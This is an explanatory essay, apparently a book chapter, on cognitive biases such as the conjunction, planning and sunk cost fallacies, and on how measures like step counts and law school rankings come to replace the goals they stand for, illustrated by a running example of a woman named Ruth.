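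That answer breaks the *conjunction rule*, which says that two things cannot be more probable together than either is alone:

P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, given teller) ≤ P(teller)

The second factor is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and 90% of bank tellers like her are feminists, the chance that she is both is 4.5%. The rule holds for any probabilities, which is useful because nobody can look up the true probability of Linda's job, and Tversky and Kahneman accept that people who know different things may reasonably disagree about it. The rule only requires each person's probabilities to be consistent with one another.

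Their explanation is that the students answered the easier question of how much Linda resembles a typical member of each group. Another 88 students ranked the possibilities by resemblance alone, and 85% put "feminist bank teller" below "feminist" but above "bank teller". In the main study, the average rankings by probability and by resemblance correlated at 0.98. Resemblance is often a fair guide to probability, since common things tend to look typical. But adding a fitting detail to a description makes it resemble Linda more, even though the detail can only lower its probability.

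Tversky and Kahneman then tried various ways to help people see the rule. For some of these, they used a different problem, in which people had to estimate the share of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack and the share who were both over 55 and had had one.

| Version of the problem | People | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: which is more probable? | 142 | 85% |
| Linda: "bank teller whether or not" she is a feminist | 75 | 57% |
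| Linda: which would you bet on to win $10? | 60 | 56% |
| Linda: graduate students with statistics training | 64 | 36% |
| Health survey: percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Health survey: how many men out of 100? | 117 | 25% |
| The same, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 360 | 11% |

People may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist when they see it beside "feminist bank teller". But most people still broke the rule when the "whether or not" wording ruled out that reading. The pattern also remained when Tversky and Kahneman gave the two descriptions to separate groups, who could not compare them.

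Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated a later version of this test with 1,032 people. They asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. The average answer was 9.9 for bank tellers but 18.8 for bank tellers and feminists. Changing the wording to "and are feminists" made no real difference, which counts against the theory that people take "and" to mean "or". The error evidently depends on the case, because it did not appear with a second character, James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. People put the number of Republicans like him at 18.4 and the number of Republicans and artists at 15.2.

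Like the Linda problem, a plan involves a conjunction, because it succeeds only if every step does. Suppose Ruth will be fit by summer if she finds a class, gets a place, keeps her Tuesdays free, stays well and likes the teacher. If each of these is 90% likely and they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Her plan is so coherent that 59% seems too low. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios overestimate a plan's chance of success, because success takes a series of likely steps, while failure can happen in many ways that each look unlikely.

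### Plans that run late

People commit the *planning fallacy* when they are confident that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit it. Four had still not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their best estimate, and only 48.7% finished by the date they had predicted assuming everything went as badly as possible.

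The students' predictions correlated at 0.77 with their actual times, so those who expected to take longer generally did. A supervisor could have made quite good forecasts by adding three weeks to each prediction.

In a further study, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts concerned plans and how the work would go, 3% possible problems and 7% past experience. People tended to blame earlier delays on outside, temporary causes specific to that occasion, so those delays seemed irrelevant to the next prediction. The tendency to underestimate disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their past experience with the new prediction. People predicting how long someone else would take overestimated instead.

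The same paper found the bias in everyday tasks. Students expected to finish a piece of schoolwork in 5.8 days and took 10.7. For chores like cleaning a flat or mending a bicycle, they predicted 5.0 days and took 9.2. *Backward planning* lists later studies with similar results for personal, academic and work tasks.

People do not always underestimate how long tasks take. *From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012) reviewed research on such predictions. According to the technology site Silicon Canals, it found underestimates to be more common than overestimates in engineering and management studies, but not in psychology as a whole. The difference may depend partly on whether people are predicting working time or a completion date. Eight hours of work can take four days if other things interrupt it, and Buehler's thesis students were predicting a date. Ruth may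 know that a programme consists of twenty sessions and still be wrong about finishing it by June.

### Staying because one has paid

Suppose Ruth pays $600 for a year at a gym and then finds that the treadmill hurts her knee. A free swimming group would suit her better, but she keeps going to the gym to avoid wasting the money. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines the *sunk cost effect* as the tendency for unrecoverable past investments to affect people's decisions. The standard here is that only future costs and benefits should count, and the $600 is gone whether Ruth swims or not.

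Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested the effect in 1985 on 60 people buying season tickets at a university theatre. They randomly charged each buyer the full price of $15 or gave a discount of $2 or $7. All the buyers had come ready to pay full price, so the groups should have been equally keen on theatre. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid in full used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The difference disappeared in the second half. Arkes and Blumer suggested that people do not want to appear wasteful, and that an unused ticket feels like waste.

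The sunk cost effect has replicated unevenly. Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro sold water purifier to households in Zambia at randomly varied prices and found no consistent sign that paying more made people use it more. Petrov and colleagues repeated three experiments from 2001 that had suggested people care less about sunk time than about sunk money. One replication produced the same result, but with a weaker effect. Another showed a sunk cost effect for both time and money, with a larger one for time, and the third showed none of the effects being tested. Sunk costs seem to affect some hypothetical choices, but it is unclear how often they affect choices in daily life.

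The effect can even help a person reach their goal. John Gourville and Dilip Soman found that health club members who paid twice a year went most often just after paying. If Ruth's knee were healthy and her only problem were the temptation to stay on the sofa, a reluctance to waste $600 would be good for her.

### Evidence that suits

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek out, notice and trust evidence that fits what one already believes. *Motivated reasoning* is holding conclusions one dislikes to a tougher standard than conclusions one wants. Ruth has believed that hard exercise is dangerous ever since her neighbour died, and the belief suits her because she dislikes running. She reads every report of a runner who collapsed, but when an article praises vigorous exercise, she wonders who paid for it.

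In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read two studies, one finding that capital punishment deterred murder and one finding that it did not. The researchers had invented both studies and swapped their methods for half the students, so that neither conclusion had better research behind it. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and each said it held its original view more strongly afterwards.

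It can be partly reasonable to trust a study less because it contradicts what you believe. Suppose Ruth is 90% sure that hard exercise is dangerous. She thinks that 80% of studies are sound and always right, while the rest are worthless and come out either way at random. On her view, the chance that a study is sound and finds hard exercise safe is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the chance that it is worthless and finds the same is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If she reads a study with that finding, she should therefore think it 56% likely to be worthless (0.10 / 0.18). For a study that agrees with her, the same calculation gives 12%. But the unwelcome study should still lower her confidence from 90% to 50%. If she then reads one that agrees with her, her confidence should return to 90%, and no higher. Lord's students had read one study on each side, yet they reported that their views had become more extreme.

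The finding that people judge evidence more favourably when it supports their views has held up well. Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments on political bias in 2019 and found a moderate effect of similar size among liberals and conservatives. This bias also matters when people check AI systems' answers. The finding that reading evidence hardens people's existing opinions has not held up. In survey experiments that Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock published in 2020, including one on capital punishment, people on both sides shifted their views slightly toward the evidence they read.

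Political opinions seldom do much harm to the people who hold them, but beliefs about their own health can. In 1992, Ditto and David Lopez gave students a strip of paper that supposedly tested saliva for an enzyme deficiency. It was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Students who thought that no change meant bad news watched the strip for longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

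### Predicting what one will enjoy

People often choose by imagining how each option will feel. Psychologists call this *affective forecasting*, and studies usually find that people overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect them. They picture the event and leave out everything else that will fill their days. They also forget how quickly they get used to things.

People tend to underestimate how much they will enjoy exercise. *The Invisible Benefits of Exercise* (2011), by Matthew Ruby, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, covers four studies and 279 adults, and compares predicted with actual enjoyment. People enjoyed their workouts more than they had expected to, whether they did yoga or lifted weights and whether the session was moderate or hard. The researchers think this is because people give too much weight to the start of a workout, which is typically unpleasant. When the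 researchers corrected for this, people expected to enjoy exercise more and had stronger intentions to do it.

Ruth may stay at home in the evenings because she expects a session to be worse than it is, even if she has no present bias. Her attendance record would look the same with either bias, but the remedies differ, because a fine for missing a session would not correct her forecast.

*Time heals all wounds* found an inconsistency in people's beliefs about how long feelings last. The experiment randomly assigned 88 students to estimate how long either their own feelings or other people's would take to fade by one point on a scale. On average, they estimated 151 days for themselves and 107 for others. These averages can hardly both be right, because each student is also one of the "other people" from everyone else's point of view. The gap disappeared for a two-point change.

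Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the apparent overestimation comes from a mismatch between questions. People predict how they will feel about an event, but researchers later ask how they feel in general. When Levine's team made the questions match, people predicted the strength of their feelings fairly well. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who did much of the original research, replied that many studies with clear questions still find the bias. Levine's objection seems to apply less to the exercise findings, because both the predictions and the reports concerned the workout.

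### The steps people skip

People can also pursue a goal badly without being biased in any particular direction. *Humans are not automatically strategic* (Salamon, 2010), an essay on the reasoning forum LessWrong, responds to a post about an imaginary man who wants to be the best comedian ever and prepares by watching reruns of a Garfield cartoon. Salamon compares people with an eight-year-old taking a calculus test. The child fails because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones, so there is no need to suppose a fear of success. She argues that most ways of pursuing a goal are likewise ineffective, and that neither evolution nor culture has pushed people strongly towards the few that work.

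According to Salamon, people do not automatically:

- ask what they are trying to achieve
- ask how they could tell whether they had achieved it, and track their progress
- become curious about information that would help
- gather that information, for instance by asking how others have reached the same goal
- test many different methods, including unfamiliar ones
- put most of their remaining effort into the methods that work best
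- check that the goal is really theirs, and settle their doubts about it in advance
- use their surroundings and company to keep themselves motivated

Instead, they act from habit or impulse, or choose something they associate with the goal. Ruth may have bought her step counter, for example, because it seemed like the sort of thing healthy people own. Salamon's explanation is that the part of the mind that uses words reasons much better than the part that moves people to act. She knows that a glass floor will hold her, but knowing this does not automatically change how she feels about walking on it.

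The essay offers examples but no data. Its estimate that perhaps 5% of people could see the use of these steps once someone pointed them out is an unsupported guess, and some readers thought it far too low. But its main claim has some support elsewhere. The students in Buehler's study hardly thought about how long their earlier assignments had taken, although that information was readily available and would have helped.

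Several readers replied that people skip these steps because they rely on one another. Someone who copies the career or the exercise class of people she trusts benefits from their experience without doing the research herself. This works well when the world is stable, but customs lag behind when jobs and tools change quickly. Other readers pointed out that systematic testing takes time, and that a decent guess is often the better choice. One complained that the forum preferred debating biases to the boring work of correcting them, although people can get much better at pursuing their goals with practice.

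A more recent essay, *Irrationality is Socially Strategic* (2026), proposes that when bad reasoning resists correction, it is nearly always part of a solution to some social problem. Ruth's belief that running is dangerous might spare her from telling her athletic friends that she finds it dull. If so, statistics on heart attacks would not change her mind until she had another way of handling her friends. This is plausible for beliefs that people defend in front of others, but it explains the planning fallacy less well. Buehler and colleagues told some students in advance that their predictions would be checked for accuracy. That should have discouraged them from giving optimistic predictions to look efficient, but they were just as optimistic as the other students.

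### Are these really errors?

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show people to be irrational. He held that philosophers get the rules of good reasoning by organizing ordinary people's considered intuitions, much as linguists get the grammar of English from its speakers. A linguist could find that speakers make slips of the tongue, but not that they all have English grammar wrong. Similarly, Cohen argued, an experiment could show that people had made a slip, didn't know the relevant mathematics or were misled by a trick question, but not that their basic capacity to reason was faulty.

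Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected that people can endorse bad rules after reflection. Plenty of gamblers are confident that red is due after a run of black, but they are wrong. The evidence on what people think of the Linda problem after reflection is mixed. In interviews and class discussions, most of Tversky and Kahneman's untrained students did not defend their answers, and one remarked, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." This supports Cohen's view, because it suggests that they accepted the rule and had made a mistake in applying it. But when the researchers showed 58 students the correct argument next to one based on resemblance, 65% found the resemblance argument more convincing.

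Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, raised a different objection to the standard. Some statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events, in which case no law of probability covers the single question of Linda's job. He also argued that people reason well when they receive information in a form they can use. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts the 1996 exchange in which he claimed that many biases, including the conjunction fallacy, disappear when problems use counts such as "how many out of 100".

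Using counts cut errors from 65% to 25% in the health survey, but the Linda effect persisted with counts in the experiment by Chandrashekar and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the studies' designs. In the health survey, everyone estimated both numbers and could see that one group of men contained the other, while each person in the replication saw only one description of Linda. Counts seem to help people notice that the rule applies, without weakening the impression that Linda is a feminist. In daily life, people usually see only one description, as in the replication.

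Gigerenzer's more lasting proposal is *ecological rationality*, which judges a mental shortcut by how well it works in the surroundings where people use it. He and Daniel Goldstein asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. The correct answer, San Diego, was chosen by 62% of the Americans and all of the Germans, many of whom chose it because they had never heard of San Antonio. Choosing the familiar name works because large cities get mentioned more often. Ruth's reliance on vivid memories would also work if she remembered deaths in proportion to how often they happen, but it misleads her because journalists report a marathon runner's heart attack and not a sedentary person's.

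Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked for evidence on whether the researchers' standard or the participants' was right. If researchers were applying the wrong rule, the most able participants might be expected to reject it too. Random slips, meanwhile, should have little connection with ability. In several studies around 2000, Stanovich and West found that students with higher scores on university entrance tests gave the textbook answer more often, including on the Linda problem. They found no such link for a few disputed problems, and thought the textbook answers to those were more doubtful.

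The argument is suggestive, although able students may simply be better at guessing what a psychologist wants to hear. It is also of little use for the biases that matter most for goals. In 2008 Stanovich and West reported that sunk cost effects and one-sided reasoning had almost no relation to intelligence when participants could not see which comparison the researchers were making.

### The cost of thinking

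Ecological rationality leaves open how good a shortcut has to be. Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, had proposed in the 1950s that people *satisfice*, meaning that they take the first option that is good enough. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, contrast this with a stricter idea called bounded optimality, which requires an agent to do at least as well as any other with the same computing resources. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar requirement to the human mind. Their standard, *resource rationality*, means making the best use of limited time, information and computing power:

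best way of thinking = the one that maximises (expected value of the result − expected cost of the thinking)

Suppose Ruth is choosing an exercise class and values each hour of her time at 2 units. The class she finds after one hour of research is worth 10 units on average. After two hours it is worth 13, and after three hours 14.5. Subtracting the value of her time leaves net gains of 8, 9 and 8.5, so she should stop after two hours, even though she would probably find a better class in the third. Someone who knew every class in town might call her choice a mistake, but searching for another hour would leave her worse off on average.

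Lieder and Griffiths use this standard to explain particular biases. With Ming Hsu, they argued in 2018 that someone who has time to recall only a few examples should give extra weight to extreme ones, because overlooking a possible disaster can do great harm. On this account, Ruth gives her neighbour's death so much weight because favouring extreme examples is sensible when time is short. This explains a snap decision well enough, but it is less convincing for someone who has had years to look up the figures.

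Resource-rational analysis also risks explaining too much, since almost any behaviour is optimal if one assumes that thinking takes enough time or effort. One way to check is to offer large rewards for correct answers. Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues did this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, offering some of them more than a month's income for solving problems that people commonly get wrong. These students spent 40% longer on the problems but did only slightly better, if at all. Lieder and Griffiths could reply that the students were already doing the best they could with the minds they had. That may be true, but then a resource-rational person can still be badly wrong and would benefit from a better method. To counter the planning fallacy, for example, Ruth could spend a minute recalling how long her last three fitness programmes took.

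### What bias costs by a person's own lights

Even a genuine error may do no harm. Philosophers and economists have traditionally defended rules of consistency by pointing to the harm that breaking them could cause. Someone who prefers swimming to yoga, yoga to running and running to swimming would pay a little each time to swap her class for one she prefers, and would end up back in her original class with less money. But a real person would probably notice after one round and stop paying.

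Hal Arkes, who had run the theatre experiment, joined Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig to write *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016). They searched the research literature for evidence that people who break rules of consistency end up poorer, unhappier or less healthy, and found very little. They concluded that psychologists should judge decisions by how well they serve people in particular circumstances, and not treat consistency as a universal test.

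An earlier study points the other way. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff gave 360 adults in the Pittsburgh area tests of decision skill. The tests measured, among other things, whether people ignored sunk costs, whether their confidence matched their accuracy, and whether their estimates of risk were consistent. The last of these resembles the Linda problem, since nobody should rate dying in a terrorist attack as more likely than dying of any cause. The participants also reported which bad outcomes on a long list they had experienced, from throwing away spoiled groceries to going bankrupt. The researchers counted an outcome only if the person had had the chance to experience it, so a missed flight counted only for people who had booked one.

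People with better decision skills reported fewer bad outcomes, with a correlation of about 0.29, even after the researchers accounted for cognitive ability and social background. This is some of the evidence that Arkes and his colleagues found missing, but decision skill explains only about 8% of the variation in outcomes. The score also combines consistency with other abilities, so the result doesn't show that inconsistency itself causes the harm. Being careful might explain both good test scores and fewer bad outcomes, such as spoiled groceries. The researchers also didn't ask participants what their goals were. Most people would rather not go bankrupt, but someone who did so after risking everything on a business she believed in might not regret it.

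The harm also depends on what a person does with her mistaken belief. In Buehler's study of everyday tasks, only 38.7% of the students who had a deadline finished their schoolwork by the time they had predicted, but 80.6% met the deadline. Their optimism mostly meant working a few evenings they had expected to have free. Ruth's belief that exercise will kill her does her more harm by her own standard, because she wants to be healthy at seventy and the belief keeps her from exercise that would help. Since she never runs, she also doesn't learn from experience that running is safe.

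## When a measure replaces the goal it stood for

Ruth is afraid of running, but she still wants to be healthy and is only wrong about how. Her step count causes a different problem. When she paces the kitchen on a sore knee to reach 10,000 steps, the count seems to have replaced her health as the goal, which is goal distortion. The pacing could have other causes, though, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

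### Four explanations for one step count

The American sociologist Robert Merton described the *displacement of goals* in 1940. A bureaucracy needs reliable officials, so it trains them to follow rules strictly and promotes those who do. In time they grow attached to the rules themselves and follow them even when doing so defeats their purpose. One of Merton's examples was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials held that Balchen could not become a citizen because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States. On Merton's account, such officials' values have changed, and they now want for its own sake the rule-following they used to want as a means.

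*Goodhart's law* can apply without any change in people's values. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, while writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The usual wording, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law* (Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to incentives, because rewarding a measure also rewards manipulating it. It repeats the story that British officials in India paid a bounty on cobra skins, and that people bred cobras to collect it. The story may be a legend, but it illustrates how a measure can fail when the people manipulating it never cared about the goal and know what they are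 doing.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) introduced the term *surrogation* in *Lost in Translation* to describe managers who forget that a measure only represents a strategic aim and act as though it were the aim. For example, a manager who wants satisfied customers might come to believe that a higher survey score is the same thing as greater satisfaction. Her values haven't changed, but she has a false belief about the score.

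The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a fourth process *value capture*. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, gives three conditions for it:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer them an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified, standardised or numerical one.
3. They adopt this version unaltered, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

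Nguyen's opening example is a couple, John and Shelley, who wore step counters on a European holiday with a friend. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

Sometimes a captured person describes her values differently afterwards, like someone who took a job because she enjoyed it and now says she does it for the money. In what Nguyen calls *application capture*, she describes her values the same way as before, but she now uses the measure to judge whether she has lived up to them. An academic may judge each of her articles by its citation count yet still say that she cares about truth and understanding, so a survey of stated goals would not detect the change.

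Each explanation could fit Ruth:

| | Why Ruth paces the kitchen | What has changed | What might stop her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement of goals | Her exercise programme has a rule against missing a day, and she now cares about the rule itself | Her values | Remembering what the rule is for, and caring about that more |
| Goodhart's law | Her insurer pays her for each day above 10,000 steps | Her incentives | An end to the payments |
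| Surrogation | She thinks a higher count means that she is fitter | Her beliefs | Good evidence that pacing on a sore knee is bad for her |
| Value capture | She wants the number, or judges her health by it | Her values, or how she applies them | Working out afresh what she wants from exercise |

If Ruth paces only for the insurer's money, her health goal has not been distorted, though she may be neglecting it. Displacement and value capture are clear cases of distortion. Surrogation amounts to distortion as long as the false belief lasts, because she aims at the count while thinking she is aiming at her health.

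The causes can also follow one another. An insurer's payments might get Ruth to start counting, and pride in a streak of good days might keep her counting after the payments end.

### Why a high score disappoints

A measure can mislead even if nobody manipulates it. Suppose Ruth chooses an exercise programme by its rating in an app. Each programme has a true value to her, V, which is above or below average, and the rating adds random noise, E:

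rating = V + E

Let V and E be independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let both follow a bell curve. Ruth picks a programme with a rating of 3. The value she should expect is:

expected V = rating × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of E) = 3 × 1/2 = 1.5

A rating of 3 could come from a superb programme or from a decent one with a lucky rating. Since V and E vary equally, each accounts for half of the 3 on average.

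The noise averages zero across all programmes, so the ratings are not biased in the sense used for cognitive biases. The error arises because Ruth looks only at the top of the list, where ratings tend to be too high by luck. The longer the list, the further the top programme falls short of its rating. With ten programmes, the highest rating will be about 2.2 on average, and that programme will be worth about 1.1. With a thousand, the highest rating will be about 4.6, and that programme will be worth about 2.3.

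The top-rated programme is still Ruth's best choice in this example, even though it will probably disappoint her. That changes if some ratings are noisier than others. Suppose another programme is rated only 2, but thousands of people have reviewed it and its noise variance is 0.25. Its expected value is 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6, compared with 1.5 for the top-rated programme, so if Ruth goes by the ratings alone she picks the programme with the lower expected value.

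Goodhart's law also involves people manipulating the measure. Once instructors know that ratings bring in customers, some will give free smoothies in return for five stars. If such manipulation raises the variance of the noise from 1 to 4, a rating of 3 implies an expected value of only 3 × 1/5 = 0.6.

In all these cases a higher rating is at least weak evidence of a better programme. It is more dangerous to act on the measure directly, as Ruth does when she walks to raise her count. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) describes what statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment can improve a measure but worsen the outcome, even though the two are strongly associated. Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors once gave them certain drugs that made their heartbeats regular. In a large trial around 1990,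 more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo. Ruth's step count could mislead her in the same way. People who walk a lot tend to be healthy, but this is partly because healthy people find walking easy, so another six hundred steps may not help a sore knee.

### Testing for surrogation

Surrogation, or confusing a measure with the goal it stands for, is hard to demonstrate because a manager who chases a survey score for her bonus acts just like one who has confused the score with satisfied customers. In an online experiment for *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 people to imagine managing a town's water plant. They chose among nine ways of cutting costs, all within acceptable limits but with possible harm to water quality. Half received a fixed payment and half received a share of the savings.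 On a nine-point scale, where higher choices counted as more surrogation, the average was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with a share of the savings. Telling people that the town council was rigid or flexible made no significant difference.

Pay has a large effect, about one standard deviation. But a participant who fully understood that cheap water is not the same as good water would still have had a reason to choose the savings, because she received a share of them. The result may therefore show only Goodhart's law.

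Two experiments by Choi and colleagues come a little closer to testing beliefs. Managers whose pay depended on one measure of a strategic aim showed more surrogation than managers whose pay depended on several. Choi and colleagues explain this by the process Tversky and Kahneman saw in the Linda problem, where people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, a manager might ask whether the score is up instead of whether the company is serving its customers well. This substitution is presumably harder when several scores disagree. Both groups had money at stake, so performance pay alone cannot explain the difference, although being paid on a single measure also gives managers more reason to concentrate on it.

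*Surrogation*, a study presented at the Erasmus Research Institute of Management, provides better evidence because it removed pay altogether. Managers still surrogated when a measure was merely present. They may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't have mentioned a number unless it mattered, but they had no financial reason to favour it. *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting* (Bentley, 2019) summarises more direct evidence about belief. Unlike cobra breeders, who can exploit a measure without believing in it, people who are paid according to an imperfect measure come to think that it reflects reality better than it does.

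The Erasmus study also supported the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the aim apart. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this by scanning people's brains as they processed phrases about measures and phrases about strategies. They concentrated on regions that respond differently to concrete and abstract words, and found that measures raised and lowered activity in the same regions as concrete words did. People seem to process "survey score" somewhat as they process "hammer", and "delighted customers" more as they process "justice". Greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. This fits the theory, but careful people may simply take longer over everything and also surrogate less.

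Some remedies have worked in experiments. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers who helped choose a strategy surrogated less. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it had no detectable effect, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that taking part in the choice appears necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation, but "necessary" is too strong, because other experiments have reduced it by other means. For example, Bentley found that people distorted their decisions less and surrogated less when they could add a written explanation of their performance, even one that nobody could verify.

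In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), Kelly Wang, Mandy Cheng and Linda Chang tested whether managers would surrogate less if they could change their measures. Participants decided how to invest in new products, using either a flexible or an inflexible set of measures, in a business environment that changed either more or less. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment changed more and when one investment meant giving up another. The researchers said in UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* that having to ask whether a measure still suits the strategy reminds managers that the two are different. Because this remedy works on beliefs, it would do little for managers who already know the difference but are motivated by a bonus.

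UNSW BusinessThink cites the American bank Wells Fargo as a famous case of surrogation. The bank judged its sales by the number of accounts per customer, and staff opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' authorisation. Some executives may have believed that the number showed how loyal customers were. But the employees who opened the unauthorised accounts can hardly have believed it, so Goodhart's law explains their conduct better.

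### Law schools and their applicants

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the rankings of American law schools by the magazine US News & World Report. As Nguyen recounts their findings, law schools used to pursue different missions, such as legal research, corporate law or serving poor local communities. Applicants had to read about schools, visit them and talk to people, which led many to ask what they wanted from a legal career.

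The ranking depends mostly on incoming students' grades and admission test scores and on how many graduates find jobs. Schools that used their places and money for other purposes fell in the rankings, and their donations and applications then dropped sharply. Most schools gave up their distinctive missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the ranking formula.

This does not show that the schools' staff changed their values. A dean who cared as much as ever about legal aid for the poor might still have pursued higher test scores to keep the school open, and Nguyen accepts that incentives could explain what the schools did. Later events support this. In November 2022, Yale Law School, which had topped the rankings for decades, announced it would stop supplying data to US News, and several other law schools, including Harvard's, did the same. Yale's dean complained that the rankings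 penalised schools for supporting students going into public-interest work. Yale had less to lose than most schools by withdrawing, but a dean whose goal had become the ranking would have had little reason to make that complaint.

Espeland and Sauder's evidence about applicants comes from online discussions. Some applicants had a practical reason to care about rank, because employers do. But most seemed to care about it for its own sake. They assumed the goal was to get into the "best" school, and that the ranking showed which one that was. Nguyen regards this as a clear case of value capture.

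The evidence is good but not conclusive. Applicants who discuss law schools online probably care more about rankings than other applicants do. It is also hard to tell from an applicant's posts whether she wants the rank itself or the career she expects it to bring. And the people who applied after the rankings appeared are not the same people who applied before, so many of them may never have had another goal to lose. Nguyen's definition covers both possibilities, since a person can adopt a ready-made measure in place of values she already has or instead of forming her own.

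Another of Nguyen's examples makes incentives a less likely explanation. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the committee responsible for the index issued a long report with it, warning that the ranking grossly oversimplified quality of life. Governments mostly ignored the report and worked hard to climb the ranking, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. They may still have wanted prestige, or good news to announce before an election, but they had been told plainly that the number was not the goal, and this made little difference to what they did.

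### What proxies are good for

"Health in later life" is too vague a goal for Ruth to use in deciding whether to go out on a rainy day, or in judging afterwards whether going out was enough. A proxy such as 10,000 steps helps her do both. Nguyen, who is mainly concerned with the drawbacks of measures, accepts that step counters get people to walk more. They work partly as games do, by giving a player a clear aim and constant feedback.

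The pleasure of watching a measure rise can counter weakness of will. In the earlier example of present bias, Tuesday's session was worth −10 + 9 = −1 to Ruth on the day, so she stayed at home. Suppose the session is a walk, and watching her step count climb gives her 2 units of immediate pleasure. The walk is now worth −10 + 2 + 9 = +1, so she goes.

But her pleasure comes from steps, not health. Suppose the pool is open, and a swim would take the same effort as the walk but bring 18 units of later benefit instead of 15. Judged in advance, the swim is worth 8 units and the walk 7, even including the pleasure she takes in the score. On the day, with β at 0.6, the swim is worth −10 + 0.6 × 18 = +0.8, which is less than the walk, so she walks. Without the wristband she would have swum. The wristband therefore helps her when she would otherwise stay on the sofa, but harms her when she would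 otherwise swim.

Groups need proxies even more than individuals do, because their members have to agree on a goal. Nguyen describes, in slightly fictionalised form, a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The staff settled on a 5% increase in humanities posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour among the faculty. He would have liked to push for creativity as well, but nobody could think of a way to track it over the years as representatives came and went. The campaign lost something by leaving creativity out, even though the staff had set the targets themselves. Nguyen thinks the gain in coordination can be well worth the loss for aims such as cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating a population.

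The historian Theodore Porter explains why measures that work at a large scale leave so much out. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. It reflected what mattered to the people living there, but only they could say how big it was. Distant administrators couldn't use hides, so they used acres, which don't depend on local conditions. But if a king gave each of his soldiers ten acres, some could live well off their land while others would get a bog.

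Defenders of measurement think critics blame measures for the way people misuse them. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review compares the critics' complaints to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. Even the historian Jerry Muller, a prominent critic, says in the article that the problem is "not metrics, but metric fixation". The comparison works well for incentives, because the managers who set a bad target are responsible for it. It works less well for surrogation, because speedometers don't make people want to drive fast, while the experiments suggest that people begin to confuse a measure with its aim as soon as they have the measure in front of them.

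### Telling control from capture

Nguyen distinguishes capture from the controlled use of a proxy. Someone who wants to feel better in her body may decide to pursue a step target for a few months, and then ask whether she is happier and moves more easily. If not, she changes the target or drops it. She may think only about steps on an ordinary day and still be in control, as long as she sometimes checks whether the target serves her fuller goal and acts on the answer.

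Ruth could try to apply this test to herself. Every January, she asks whether her exercise is making her healthier. She may answer by opening the app, see that she averaged 10,400 steps a day last year and 9,100 the year before, and conclude that she is doing well. This is application capture. She has reflected sincerely, used the word "health" throughout, and feels in control, but she has used the step count to judge the step count.

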